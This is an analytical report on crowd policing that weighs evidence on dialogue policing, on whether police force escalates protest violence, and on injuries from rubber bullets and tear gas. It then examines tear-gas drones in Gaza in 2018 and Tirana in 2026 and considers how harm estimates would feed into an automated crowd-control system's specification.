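GODIAC's teams observed ten events in nine countries between November 2010 and October 2012 and interviewed 503 people, including 231 demonstrators. The teams paired police officers with researchers where possible, and only visited forces that had asked for a review. They looked for examples of the principles that Reicher, Stott, Adang and a colleague had already recommended, and turned the good examples into advice. The resulting handbook is useful, but the project did not test whether dialogue reduces violence, which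 would have required a comparison with similar protests policed without dialogue.

In their chapter *Dialogue Policing: A Means for Less Crowd Violence?*, Holgersson and Knutsson make a partly indirect case that the new Swedish tactics may reduce violence, because the tactics use techniques already known to prevent trouble in other settings. They also report that other officers have gradually come to accept the dialogue police, which matters to a police force but does not show that fewer people are injured.

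In GODIAC's most instructive case, violence broke out despite extensive police efforts at dialogue. In November 2010, almost 20,000 officers guarded a train carrying nuclear waste to a storage site at Gorleben, in the Wendland region of northern Germany. Police had met protest organisers months in advance, and on the day they deployed thirty "conflict managers" in red vests, eight loudspeaker teams and a free telephone line. The opening rally, with at least 25,000 people, was mostly peaceful. Officers later carried hundreds of protesters off the tracks, in some places calmly and by mutual agreement.

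Elsewhere along the line, activists tried to break through police lines and dig out the gravel under the rails. Police used pepper spray, batons and water cannon, and someone set a police truck on fire. The police counted 131 injured officers and attributed 78 of the injuries to protesters. Organisers claimed that police had injured up to a thousand people. The protesters wanted to stop the train and the police had to get it through, so no conversation could satisfy both. Talking did help the two sides handle the disagreement, which is presumably why so many of the sit-ins ended quietly.

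Dialogue can also fail for more ordinary reasons. GODIAC warns that once a force has a dialogue unit, other officers may treat it as an excuse to stop talking to people themselves. Stockholm police also tried dialogue with football hooligans, with poor results. The RCMP article attributes this to hooligans' different motives, and adds that provocative statements to the media damaged relations with the clubs. At Euro 2004, however, a friendly style of policing seemed to work on football crowds, possibly because the Portuguese police were mainly trying to win over ordinary fans.

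Much of this evidence comes from people close to the police. The Swedish National Police Board coordinated GODIAC, and Holgersson worked for the force whose dialogue unit he described. Holgersson and Granér (2025) later took up this problem in *Forskare som blir polisens röst i samhällsdebatten* ("Researchers who become the voice of the police in public debate"). They ask whether the Swedish police's efforts to protect their reputation influence researchers, and whether researchers with financial ties to the police criticise them less often.

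Police in other countries have adopted the idea before better evidence was available. Police in Seattle created a dialogue unit while working with Stott on a review of the city's protests, according to a report on crowd psychology published by the City of Seattle. The Open University's *From Policing the Crowd to The Portland Framework* describes new minimum standards and training for dialogue officers.

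### Dialogue or intelligence-gathering?

Activists in Sweden suspected from the start that dialogue officers were there to gather intelligence. They had some reason to, because commanders pressed the officers to do so, according to Holgersson and Knutsson. In August 2026, senior Swedish officers wrote in Police Chief Magazine that dialogue officers serve as "a sensory organ for command", and advised other forces to invest in "sensors" as well as shields.

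The usual reply is that gathering intelligence isn't the dialogue officers' job, and that whatever they pass on comes from an open conversation. They wear marked vests, and they also tell the crowd what the police plan to do and why. If they report that people are frightened because they can't find a way out of a square, the commander can open a street, and few protesters would object to that kind of report.

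This is a better answer to the charge of trickery than to the charge of intelligence-gathering. An officer who knows the organisers, their plans and their internal disagreements has useful intelligence, whatever it is called. A force could write down what dialogue officers may pass on, and to whom, since reporting the mood of a crowd is very different from naming the person who brought the fireworks. Without such a rule, protesters have only the officer's word. A drone with a loudspeaker and a camera would make the problem worse, because it would film everyone it spoke to.

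### Does force cause violence, or follow it?

The case for dialogue depends partly on the claim that police force makes protests more violent. Researchers who test this claim have to deal with reverse causation, because police tend to use force on crowds they already fear. The same problem affects software trained on police records.

Suppose police use gas at the ten most threatening of a hundred protests. Six of the ten turn violent, compared with five of the other ninety. Violence is almost eleven times as common where police used gas, but the gas may have caused all, some or none of the difference. It may even have prevented violence at the four that did not turn violent.

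In *Situational Dynamics and the Emergence of Violence in Protests*, the sociologist Anne Nassauer used more than 1,000 pieces of material, including video and documents, to reconstruct the order of events in 30 protests in the United States and Germany between 1960 and 2010. Some of the protests were violent and some were peaceful, and Nassauer looked for combinations of behaviour that set the violent ones apart. Five kinds of behaviour by police and protesters led to violence when they occurred in one of three combinations.

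One of these is the "loss of control" path, described in *Losing Control*, a chapter of Nassauer's later book. Police organisation is poor or breaks down, leaving officers unsure what is going on. When protesters then enter space that the police regard as theirs, officers feel they have lost control, fear rises, and a clash becomes more likely. Another path involves missing information. In an interview for This Is Hell!'s *Order, breakdown and the dynamics of protest violence* (2019), Nassauer listed a lack of communication between police and protesters as one reason routines fail. According to Police1, a news site for police officers, the danger is usually greatest in the first one to three hours.

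Including peaceful protests is a strength, because a researcher who studies only riots can't tell which features are unique to them. The reconstructions also show whether a police mistake came before the violence began. They cannot rule out that mistakes are more common at protests that were already difficult. A researcher who knows that a protest ended badly may also be quicker to see mismanagement in the hours before.

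For *Attitudes among Occupy DC participants about the use of violence against police* (2018), Maguire and colleagues surveyed 136 people who took part in the Occupy protests in Washington. A "non-trivial subset" approved of violence against police, and people who believed police treated protesters unfairly were more likely to approve, as the social identity model would predict. But people who already want to fight the police are also likely to judge them unfair, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. The survey also measured only attitudes, and many people who approve of violence against police will never commit it.

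Researchers with larger datasets usually use time lags to test whether force on one day predicts what happens on later days. *How State and Protester Violence Affect Protest Dynamics* (Steinert-Threlkeld, Chan and Joo, 2022) uses about 43 million tweets from Hong Kong, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain and Venezuela. Software picked out photographs of protests, counted the faces, and rated the violence by the state and by protesters on a scale from 0 to 1, which produced 4,143 daily observations from 24 cities.

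State violence of up to about 0.3 on the scale was associated with larger protests the next day. At that level, the next day's protest was 137% larger than with no state violence. Severe violence was associated with smaller protests, but only 77 of the 1,467 protest days averaged above 0.3. To reduce the risk of reverse causation, the researchers compared each city with itself and accounted for the previous day's protest size and protester violence. These steps can't account for everything the police knew that the photographs did not show, such as a tip that a much bigger march was coming.

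This kind of research is often cited as evidence that repression breeds violence, but the outcome measured here is the number of protesters. If a city specified that a system be judged by the size of the next day's crowd, the system would learn from these results that moderate force backfires and severe force succeeds. The researchers' examples of severe force include the Egyptian army's attack on two protest camps in August 2013, which killed at least 1,000 people.

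A 2025 draft paper, *Police Use of Force and Protest Dynamics*, comes closer to measuring violence. It uses 210,186 records of American protest events from 2017 to 2024, though its main models cover only the period after George Floyd's killing in May 2020. The researchers calculated daily national totals for protests, injuries, property damage and police weapons, then modelled how each total related to its own past values and to the other totals.

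Each additional protest at which police used chemical agents, such as tear gas or pepper spray, was associated with 2.1 more reported injuries among protesters that day and 1.2 more four days later. For rubber bullets and similar rounds, the figures were about 1.3 and 1.6. Five days after police fired such rounds, injuries to police also rose by about 1.5. Chemical agents were associated with more property damage on the same day, slightly less the next day and more again after that.

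The researchers checked which came first, and often found that each preceded the other. Property damage tended to precede the use of gas, and gas tended to precede further damage. They call this a feedback effect, and say they found associations, not causes. An earlier paper using similar methods, *An analysis of protesting activity and trauma through mathematical and statistical models* (2024), covered January 2020 to March 2021. It found that more protests and more protest-related deaths followed the use of rubber bullets and similar rounds.

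The daily national totals are a serious weakness. If police fire gas in Portland on Monday and someone breaks an arm at a protest in Miami on Friday, the model treats the two as possibly linked. An event that angers people nationwide could raise both figures. About 79% of the records contain no information on injuries. The police weapons may also have directly caused the recorded injuries, in which case more injuries need not mean a more violent crowd.

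Ives and Lewis studied individual protests instead. According to *Why Do Some Protests Escalate to Violence?*, Peace Science Digest's summary of their 2020 paper, a protest was more likely to turn violent the more recently it had faced state repression, and also if it was spontaneous and not well organised. Their explanation is that repression makes peaceful protest almost as risky as violent protest, which attracts people who prefer violence. The repression came before the violence but may not have caused it, because a government may have cracked down when it correctly expected trouble.

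The best way to rule out reverse causation would be to study police force that hit people more or less by accident. In Chile, a policeman's stray bullet killed a student. González and Prem (2026), in *Police Violence, Student Protests, and Educational Performance*, followed the victim's schoolmates, and students who lived near the shooting, over hundreds of protest and non-protest days. The schoolmates went to fewer street rallies but joined more boycotts of school tests, while the neighbours showed neither effect. Police had not fired because they expected trouble from that school, so reverse causation is a much less likely explanation. But the study covers only one death, and it measured whether teenagers protested, not whether they became violent.

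Struck, Wegner and colleagues (2026) review the international research in *Polizei und Protest* and report that scholars now fundamentally question whether broad policing styles, such as escalated force or negotiated management, cause or prevent violence. Some of these scholars, including Nassauer, look instead at what happens minute by minute. On specific tactics, the review finds no clear effect of selective repression, such as arresting particular activists, but concludes that indiscriminate force, such as water cannon, tear gas and rubber bullets, brings more people out and encourages violence.

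Adang's work in the Netherlands is another reason to doubt the broadest claims. In another chapter of Madensen and Knutsson's book, Adang reports observing 60 football matches and 77 protests that the authorities considered risky. About half of the violent incidents had no recognisable trigger, from the police or anyone else. The Swedish officers' statement in Police Chief Magazine that police action is "the primary variable in crowd behavior" is therefore too strong.

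The claim about indiscriminate force is the best supported of the claims. Close observation of riots, statistics on daily protests and research on individual protests all support it, and their weaknesses differ. For *Why So Many Police Are Handling the Protests Wrong* (2020), The Marshall Project asked the sociologist John Noakes whether researchers know that police escalation leads to violence in the way that chemists know what explodes. "No," Noakes replied. "But there is a general consensus." The claim that dialogue officers reduce violence still rests on case studies, most of them by people who favour the method. Researchers do not yet know how much violence a change of police style could prevent overall.

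### When police do too little

Critics of dialogue point to events where police seemed to hold back too long. In Charlottesville, Virginia, on 12 August 2017, white nationalists and counter-protesters fought in the streets while many officers stood behind barriers. A man later drove a car into a crowd of counter-protesters and killed Heather Heyer. An independent review for the city, led by the former prosecutor Timothy Heaphy, found that police had failed to keep the two sides apart or to step in when they fought. A month earlier, police in the city had drawn criticism for using tear gas on people protesting against a Ku Klux Klan rally.

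Police failed to stop the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 mainly because they were poorly prepared. Two Senate committees concluded that Capitol Police intelligence staff had seen online calls for violence but had not passed the warnings on properly. The force had no department-wide plan for the day, and many officers lacked protective equipment.

The riots in England in August 2011 support both sides of the argument. They began after police shot dead Mark Duggan in Tottenham, north London, and relatives and neighbours waited outside the police station for a senior officer to speak to them. Better communication that evening might have helped. But once the rioting started, it spread largely because people could see that the police had lost control of some streets, according to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, and it died down when thousands more officers arrived. The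 riots were not much of a test of dialogue policing. Gorringe, Stott and Rosie (2012), in *Dialogue Police, Decision Making, and the Management of Public Order*, note that Britain was already moving towards dialogue at the time, and they tested it on a series of protests instead.

In the summer of 2024, after a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, false rumours about the killer's identity spread online. Crowds attacked a mosque and hotels that housed asylum seekers. The police inspectorate later found that forces should have called in officers from around the country sooner. Many rioters had chosen their targets before they met any police, so the theory that police create the crowd's hostility explains little about how this violence began.

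At Easter 2022, riots followed a far-right activist as he toured Sweden burning copies of the Quran. The Swedish officers write in Police Chief Magazine that many of the attackers had come mainly to fight the police, and that officers needed protected vehicles and heavy equipment to hold their ground without shooting. They also argue that the crowd attacked them for being "too fair to an unpopular speaker". The people throwing stones might have said instead that the police were protecting a man who was burning their holy book.

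These cases are strong evidence against having too few officers, or officers who stand and watch, but weaker evidence against dialogue. In Lisbon, police kept riot squads out of sight but close by, and the Stockholm operation had dogs and horses as well as officers in vests. The cases are also a skewed sample, because governments order inquiries after disasters but not after the many protests where police hung back and nothing went wrong.

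Some groups refuse to talk at all. GODIAC advises police to keep trying, and to use independent mediators where protesters will not deal with an officer. In one case, pastors mediated. This takes time, and someone could be assaulted while the police wait for an answer. A specification that tells a system to hold back by default would therefore need a separate trigger for calling officers in, such as an assault in progress, that applies whether or not anyone has agreed to talk.

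## What rubber bullets and tear gas do to people in crowds

To use force on a crowd from a distance, police mostly fire projectiles that hurt on impact or release chemicals that irritate the eyes, skin and lungs. Police and manufacturers call both "less-lethal". An autonomous system choosing between waiting, talking and using tear gas needs an estimate of the harm each would do, and the label doesn't provide one. According to *Kinetic Impact Projectiles* (2022), a review by INCLO, a network of civil-liberties groups, and the medical charity Physicians for Human Rights, there is no objective definition of a lethal, less-lethal or non-lethal weapon, and the police forces and governments that buy the weapons usually decide which term applies.

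### How projectiles injure

A kinetic impact projectile is a rubber, plastic, foam or beanbag round that works by causing pain when it hits someone. It lets an officer inflict something like a baton blow from much further away.

A 1977 pilot study for the US Army concluded that severe injury becomes very likely above about 120 joules of energy. But the study used rubber balls about an inch wide, and smaller projectiles concentrate their energy on a smaller area. A pellet of birdshot, the hunting ammunition that Indian police fire at crowds in Kashmir, is about 3 millimetres wide and leaves the gun with only about 8 joules. Per square millimetre, that is roughly five times the energy of the rubber ball at 120 joules. The pellet can break the skin, and can still blind someone more than 50 metres away.

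Rubber bullets and similar rounds pose different risks at short and long range. A round is fastest as it leaves the gun, so manufacturers set minimum distances, such as 10 to 15 metres for a foam-tipped "sponge" round. But shots from further away are harder to aim, especially under stress, and the wide shapes that slow rounds down also make their flight less predictable. An officer who aims at a stone-thrower's leg from 40 metres may hit his face, or one of the people who are nearly always behind him in a crowd.

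Cartridges that hold several projectiles make this worse, because the shot spreads in a cone. At 40 metres it covers four times the area it covers at 20. During the Chilean protests of 2019, police fired cartridges of twelve hard pellets, which caused more than 400 eye injuries. In Johannesburg in March 2021, police fired two-ball cartridges during a student protest and killed Mthokozisi Ntumba, a 35-year-old civil servant who was leaving a medical clinic.

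Following the instructions for using these weapons doesn't remove the risk. Some guidelines tell officers to aim at the torso and others at the legs, but a shot at the height of an adult's thigh is also at the height of a small child's head. In Bogotá in 2019, an unmodified beanbag round that met the manufacturer's specifications killed Dilan Cruz, an 18-year-old protester.

### How tear gas injures

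Tear gas is usually CS, a powder that a heat charge in the canister scatters into the air. It activates pain receptors in the eyes, skin and airways, so people weep, cough and struggle to keep their eyes open. Pepper spray contains the chemical that makes chillies hot and has similar effects through a different receptor. Most people feel better within an hour, according to INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights' *Chemical Irritants* (2023).

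The harm depends on the dose, which toxicologists often express as concentration (in milligrams per cubic metre of air) multiplied by minutes of exposure. For CS, a dose of 4 to 20 incapacitates half of the people who breathe it, and a dose of 25,000 to 100,000 would kill half. The centre of an outdoor cloud can reach 2,000 milligrams per cubic metre. Someone standing there would get an incapacitating dose in under a second, but would take more than twelve minutes to reach the bottom of the lethal range. Most people can get out of the cloud long before that, and this wide margin between incapacitating and lethal doses is the best argument that CS is safe.

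The margin is much narrower indoors. A dose that kills half of a group is also a poor guide to safety, because weaker people die at lower doses. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights cite a more cautious estimate, that ten minutes at 140 milligrams per cubic metre can be lethal. *Collateral damage* (Chakhunashvili, Gunashvili and colleagues, 2025) reports that the canisters found at protests in Tbilisi, Georgia, in late 2024 held 23 grams of CS each. If one went off in a closed 60-square-metre flat with ordinary ceilings, and the powder spread evenly, the concentration would be about 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

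*Exposure to the Riot Control Agent CS and Potential Health Effects* (Dimitroglou, Rachiotis and Hadjichristodoulou, 2015) reviewed 35 studies and linked the life-threatening and long-term effects to enclosed spaces. A dense crowd outdoors can have some of the same effect as an enclosed space. People at the front can't leave until those behind them move, so they breathe the gas for longer. If police respond by firing more canisters, the concentration rises. On some nights in 2020, police in Portland, Oregon, used chemical munitions more than twenty times, according to *Health issues and healthcare utilization among adults*, a survey of people exposed there. Children are at greater risk because they are smaller and take more breaths per minute.

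Gas can also kill people by causing a stampede. *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) leaves such deaths out of its main count, which has two deaths. It separately lists four stampedes that followed the use of irritants and killed at least 89 people in total: at least 20 at a stadium in Egypt in 2015, 15 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 11 in Zimbabwe, both in 2014, and 43 in South Africa in 2001.

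### The numbers injured, disabled and killed

The same research group reviewed projectiles separately in *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017), which found 26 usable studies of injuries from protests, arrests and other settings. Haar then co-wrote the update, *Lethal in Disguise 2* (INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights, 2023), which covers more recent medical literature.

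| Review | Weapon | Literature from | People counted | Permanently disabled | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haar and colleagues | Projectiles | 1990–2017 | 1,984 | 300 | 53 |
| INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights | Projectiles | 2016–2021 | 2,190 | 945 | 12 |
| Haar and colleagues | Irritants | 1990–2015 | 5,131 | 58 | 2 |
| INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights | Irritants | 2015–2022 | 119,113 | 19 | 14 |

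How badly a projectile injures someone depends heavily on where it hits. In the 2017 review, 261 of 310 eye injuries blinded the eye, while 7 of 738 injuries to arms and legs caused a permanent disability. Hits to the head or neck caused about half of the deaths.

Birdshot in Kashmir accounts for 76% of the people counted in the later projectile figures, and metal projectiles caused all twelve deaths. The figures are strong evidence against firing birdshot at crowds, but they provide little evidence about the foam rounds that many other police forces use.

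The figure of 119,113 is even easier to misread. *As Tear Gas Injures More Than 119,000 People*, a 2023 press release from INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights, described these people as injured "during protests". But 104,940 of them come from three papers based on poison-centre records and national databases, and only 11 of the 41 studies concerned injuries at demonstrations. The earlier irritant review has a similar problem, since 3,671 of its 5,131 people come from an American poison-control system's records of pepper spray.

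The later review attributes all 14 deaths, most of them in Iraq, to canisters that struck people, although another passage in the same chapter mentions a death from gas inside a home. Direct hits caused 59 recorded injuries, 55 of them to the head. Such head injuries are an obvious concern for drones that drop canisters.

Newer clinical studies suggest that some effects of tear gas may last longer than people assume. Chakhunashvili and colleagues surveyed 347 people who had attended the Tbilisi protests. At least thirty days later, 44% still reported fatigue and 34% a cough. The researchers also recorded heart traces from 69 of them and from 31 people who had stayed away. The P wave, one part of the trace, was abnormal in 35 of the protesters and 3 of the others.

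The difference is striking, but the 69 had volunteered for an examination, and people with symptoms were probably more likely to volunteer. People who had been at more of the gassed protests also didn't have more abnormal traces, which they might have had if the gas were responsible. *Short-term health effects of tear agents chlorobenzylidenemalononitrile and oleoresin capsicum*, a study of protesters in Santiago, states that most effects last less than two weeks, except in some people with conditions such as asthma. The participants reported their own symptoms.

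Recent reports on projectiles fit the older pattern. *Verification and optimization of impact-response consistency in human thoracic targets*, an engineering paper from September 2026, mentions dozens of chest injuries from police projectiles during the 2025 unrest in Los Angeles. *From Mechanisms to Meaningful Recovery*, a 2026 review of brain injury, reports that doctors in Iran saw more young patients with pellet injuries to the head, face or eyes.

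### Injured out of how many?

The reviews mostly count people who saw a doctor and whose cases were then reported in a journal. These totals can't be used to calculate the chance that a particular shot or exposure to tear gas will injure someone, because that would also require the number of rounds police fired or the number of people who breathed the gas.

*Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* (Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman, 2021) describes 14 patients who came to one hospital within 48 hours. That count alone doesn't establish the risk per round, which would be far higher if police had fired 50 rounds nearby than if they had fired 5,000.

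How researchers choose cases can also distort the proportions. One study in the 2017 projectile review covered only fatal injuries, so all 17 people in it had died. Another covered 154 people with eye injuries, all of whom had a permanent disability. Those two studies supply about a third of the review's deaths and half of its disabilities. The review's 53 deaths among 1,984 people (2.7%) therefore don't give the chance of dying after being hit.

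Such figures can even make the less dangerous of two weapons look worse. Suppose police fire weapon A 10,000 times, and 100 people go to hospital, 50 of them with severe injuries. They fire weapon B 200 times, and 40 people go to hospital, 10 of them with severe injuries. A looks twice as dangerous among the patients, because half of its injuries are severe compared with a quarter of B's, but each shot from B is ten times as likely to cause a severe injury.

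The reviews also miss many injured people. Some stay away from hospitals because they fear arrest or can't afford treatment, and others have bruises that no doctor would write up. The reviews therefore probably undercount injuries and overstate the share that are severe. Haar and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reliably estimate the risk to an exposed person. Dimitroglou and colleagues found some studies that reported attack rates (the share of exposed people who fall ill), but these ranged from 12% to 40%.

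Police could supply much of the missing data. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights want officers to record the model of each weapon, how many of each they used, the distance, the duration and any injuries. Researchers could combine those records with an estimate of how many people were within range to roughly estimate the risk of injury per use.

### The police case

Police argue that without these weapons, officers would have to use batons or guns. The engineering paper on chest injuries calls projectiles an effective supplement to lethal weapons. Almost any rubber round is better than a bullet, if officers would otherwise have fired one. The weapons also protect officers by letting them keep their distance from a crowd that is throwing stones, rather than walk into it.

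The best evidence for this argument concerns pepper spray. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of real police encounters. In the better studies, spray injured about 6% of the people police used it on, compared with 31% for physical force and 41% for batons. Including the weaker studies raised the figure for spray to 20%.

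The review did not set out to cover projectiles, but one of its studies found that people were 9.45 times as likely to be injured by impact munitions, including beanbag rounds and pepper balls, as by other kinds of force. The comparison may be unfair, because police may save these weapons for the most dangerous people. Conversely, if officers start to use a weapon on people who pose little threat, its injury rate may fall without the weapon becoming any safer.

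These are also mostly studies of encounters with individual suspects. An officer can usually aim a hand-held spray at one person, but gas from a canister reaches everyone nearby.

A weapon that injures fewer people per use can still raise total injuries if police use it more. With injury rates of 6% for spray and 41% for batons, spray would injure fewer people overall until police used it on nearly seven times as many people as batons. Spray therefore probably reduces injuries when it replaces a baton charge, but adds to them when police would otherwise have kept talking.

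Haar and colleagues question whether projectiles suit either of the main jobs police have at a riot. Officers have to get close to arrest someone, and the rounds are most dangerous at close range. To clear a street, officers need people to walk away, which is harder for someone in severe pain.

None of these reviews compares similar protests with and without the weapons, so their effect on total injuries is unknown. The American draft study of daily protest totals found only associations, so it cannot show whether the weapons change total injuries either. The police case is reasonable for spray aimed at one violent person, but much weaker for gas or scattering shot fired at a crowd, because police would never have used a baton or a gun on most of the people hit.

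### "Less-lethal" as a number

Suppose the software monitoring the square with 1,000 people has to choose between using tear gas and talking to the crowd, and tries to minimise the number of people who need hospital treatment. It predicts that tear gas would prevent four more injuries from stones than talking would, and would reach everyone.

The choice then depends on whether the gas puts more or less than 0.4% of the crowd in hospital. If the specification sets the risk at 0.1%, gas appears to injure one person and prevent four injuries, so the system uses it. If the risk is set at 1%, gas appears to injure ten people, so the system sends someone to talk to the crowd instead. Nobody has good enough data to say which figure is right.

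If the specification assigns "less-lethal" weapons a harm of nearly zero, even a tiny predicted benefit justifies gas. The system would use it as soon as someone threw a stone, and then again, because it would rate the second canister as nearly harmless too. People can also underestimate the harm. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, a 2024 review of eye injuries, warns that underreporting the risks may contribute to the weapons' "prolonged and increasingly liberal use".

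A system that learns its objective from police records could wrongly learn that tear gas is harmless. This would happen if nobody followed up with the people who ran away and the software counted their blank injury entries as zero injuries.

A harm term should add up the expected harm to everyone the weapon could reach, not only its target. It can be written as H = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + C, where p is each person's chance of injury, s is how serious that injury would be, and C is the expected harm from a crush. Estimating these values requires at least five inputs, and a drone could measure only some of them well.

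| Input | Why it matters | What a drone could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Harm from gas rises with concentration and time | Canisters released and perhaps wind, but not what each person breathes |
| Distance | Close shots hit harder and long shots stray | Range to one person, quite accurately until people start running |
| Body part | Eye injuries often blind, while limb injuries rarely disable | Where the weapon points, but not where scattered shot will land |
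| Bystanders | Everyone within reach shares the risk | A rough head count, but not who has asthma or is standing under a roof |
| Exits | People who can't leave get a higher dose, and may be crushed | Open streets, but not locked doors or blocked stairwells |

Engineers may build the harm term from only distance and head counts because these are the easiest to measure, but doing so assumes that the other inputs make no difference. A safer default is to assume the worst plausible value for any input the drone can't measure. For example, if it can't see a street's exits, it would treat the street as having none.

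Some risks are better handled with a ban than with a numerical penalty. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights want police to stop using multi-projectile rounds at protests, and to consider exits and airflow before releasing gas. A rule such as "no gas unless an officer on the ground has confirmed two open exits" works even if nobody knows the risk per canister. It also keeps someone involved who is at the scene and can check the exits. This matters because the two groups worry that remote operation limits judgements about when to use force, on whom and how much.

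## Tear gas dropped from drones: Gaza in 2018 and Tirana in 2026

A drone lets an officer drop tear gas on people without being near them. The first recorded use was in Gaza in 2018, when the Israeli military flew such drones over weekly border protests. Albanian police reportedly used similar drones in Tirana, the capital, on 28 November 2026. People flew the drones in both places, and no report mentions software choosing where the gas went. But anyone who automates such a drone will probably start from the way people already use it.

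### The Gaza drones

*The Gaza Strip and Israel*, a case study by INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights, describes a drone that carries a camera and can release several gas capsules one at a time or all at once. The Israeli company ISPRA makes the capsules, and SPECRYS, also Israeli, makes the system that fires them.

Soldiers also fired live ammunition during these protests, killing about 200 Palestinian protesters and injuring thousands. Nothing in the case study suggests that soldiers shot less because they had drones, though using drones in place of rifles would have saved lives.

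The main objection in the case study is that the gas fell on peaceful protesters, including children and older people, as well as violent ones. In two incidents it fell on people who were not at the protest. A foreign correspondent reported seeing a drone drop gas about 500 metres beyond the border, above a communal tent occupied by women and children. A United Nations commission of inquiry found that a drone had dropped gas on a field hospital clearly marked with medical symbols.

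The commission's finding is stronger evidence than one reporter's sighting, but neither shows how often this happened or why. The operator may have mistaken the tent for a gathering of protesters, released the gas in the wrong place, or hit the tent deliberately. A camera does little to prevent that first mistake, because a tent full of families looks much the same from the air as a tent full of protesters.

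The hospital, by contrast, was visibly marked. A rule against releasing gas at listed places would be among the easiest to program, and software might well follow it more reliably than a tired operator.

Israeli police adopted tear gas drones in 2022. That January, thousands of people protested in the Negev, in southern Israel, against the dispossession of Palestinian Bedouin citizens. Police dispersed them with sponge rounds, stun grenades and tear gas from drones. In April and May, police used the drones at the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem in response to riots in the compound. Photographs showed worshippers, some elderly, running in all directions as several capsules fell from one drone.

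Police normally use gas to make a crowd leave by a particular route. A line of officers at one end of a street makes it obvious which way to go, but a capsule that lands in the middle of a crowd drives people outwards in every direction, including into each other. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights warn that gas from the air may cause chaos instead of an orderly dispersal, and they doubt that police can use such an inaccurate weapon proportionately.

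### A warning from 2015

Three years before the Gaza protests, Michael Crowley warned about this kind of weapon in *Tear Gassing By Remote Control*, a report for a project of the Oxford Research Group, a British think tank. According to The Intercept, Crowley found companies around the world promoting drones that could drop pepper spray on people, ground robots that could fire many projectiles at protesters, and devices that could flood a prison with gas at the flick of a switch.

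Some of the products needed no operator. A German company sold a machine that released tear gas automatically when it detected a possible robbery. Such a machine has only a trigger, a target (whoever is in the room) and one permitted action, so automatic gas release doesn't require advanced AI. The difficult part is using it in a public square, where most people have done nothing to set it off.

Crowley feared the "blanket application" of gas to large peaceful gatherings and the spread of autonomous weapons. The reports from Gaza describe something close to the first, but they do not support the second, because soldiers were still flying the drones.

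### The months before the Tirana protest

The demonstration in Tirana was one of a series that had begun in late May. Cimili reports that the first protests opposed a luxury tourism development on Albania's southern coast, linked to an investment firm founded by Jared Kushner, the US president's son-in-law. Students joined in September, demanding better education and living standards, and many of their demonstrations turned violent. By November, protesters were calling for Prime Minister Edi Rama to resign.

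Police were already using drones to watch these protests. Gashi (2026) reports in *Rrëzohet droni i policisë* that one came down on a central boulevard on 31 October, and that officers hurried to recover it before protesters could take it.

On 9 November, the opposition politician Erald Kapri questioned the police director, Skënder Hita, in a parliamentary committee about four water-cannon trucks and the drones that police had used at protests. Hita replied that a partner country had donated the new equipment, according to *Pajisjet e reja për shpërndarjen e protestuesve* (2026), an article on the Albanian news site Albeu. The exchange doesn't establish whether the donated equipment included drones that could drop gas.

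### 28 November, hour by hour

The protest fell on Albania's independence day. 24 Orë's *Shikoni pamjet* (2026), a news item with a headline hostile to the government, put the number of police at nearly 2,000. News reports give this rough order of events:

- Before the protest: Police check vehicles on the main roads into Tirana. People arrive from across Albania and from abroad.
- Afternoon: Thousands of people protest, peacefully at first. Small masked groups then smash ministry windows. Some protesters throw rocks and Molotov cocktails at the police and attack street cameras with wooden sticks. Police use tear gas and water cannon.
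- By 15:54: Part of the crowd has tried to reach the prime minister's offices, and police have stopped it. Social media posts claim that drones are dropping gas directly over the crowd.
- About 16:00: Protesters have withdrawn to Skanderbeg Square, the city's main square. A water-cannon truck is still firing.
- 17:00: Protesters are still in the square, and police drop tear gas from drones.
- Later: The crowd moves to the city hall, where a group hits the windows with sticks. Police use more gas and water.

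The 15:54 entry comes from Oslobođenje's *Sukobi u Tirani na Dan nezavisnosti* (2026), a Bosnian newspaper report published at that time. It attributed the drone claims to social media. The 17:00 entry comes from 24 Orë's *Tymi mbulon sheshin “Skënderbej”, policia hedh gaz lotsjellës nga dronët* (2026). If both are right, police used gas drones over at least an hour.

It would also have been dark by the second time, since the sun sets in Tirana at about a quarter past four in late November. The drone's operator would have been looking through smoke at a square lit by street lamps. Thermal cameras can help in the dark, but they don't show who threw a rock earlier in the day.

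The Associated Press story by Cimili describes tear gas and water cannon but doesn't mention drones. This omission is only weak evidence against the reports, because a journalist in a crowd spread over several streets could easily have missed a drone or not known what released the gas.

Other evidence supports the reports. Gazeta Telegraf's *Jo vetëm nga toka, policia hedh gaz lotsjellës edhe me dron* (2026) states as fact that police spread gas over the crowd from the air as well as from the ground. The ombudsman, who had monitors at the protest, later listed gas dropped by drones among the weapons police had used. No outlet has reported that police confirmed using the drones, but they very likely did.

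### The downed device

The main clue to where the equipment came from is a photograph of a fallen device, which Gazeta Shqip published at 18:57 that evening. According to the newspaper, the circuit board bore the words "SPECRYS – Crystal Grating Technology" and a label with the serial number 304. Three hours later, the newspaper Koha Jonë ran the story under the headline *Droni izraelit i rrëzuar sot po ngre shumë pikëpyetje!* (2026), which called the drone Israeli.

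Gazeta Shqip cited the INCLO case study when it identified SPECRYS as an Israeli maker of gas-dropping systems, so the two sources aren't independent on this point. The photograph is evidence that a device carrying the company's name was in Tirana that day, but the claim that police were flying it and had used it to drop gas comes from reports from the scene. If it was the same model as in Gaza, the operator could have released capsules singly or together, but nobody has reported which the Albanian police did.

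The newspaper also asked which contract the police had bought the system under and how much they had paid. If the system was part of the donation that Hita described, there may be no purchase contract to publish, but a deed of gift might show who the donor was and any conditions on use.

24 Orë's *Dronët me gaz lotsjellës* claims in its headline that Albanian police copied the methods of Israeli police in Gaza. The evidence for this is weak. The military, not the police, used the drones in Gaza, and buying from the same manufacturer doesn't mean following the same rules.

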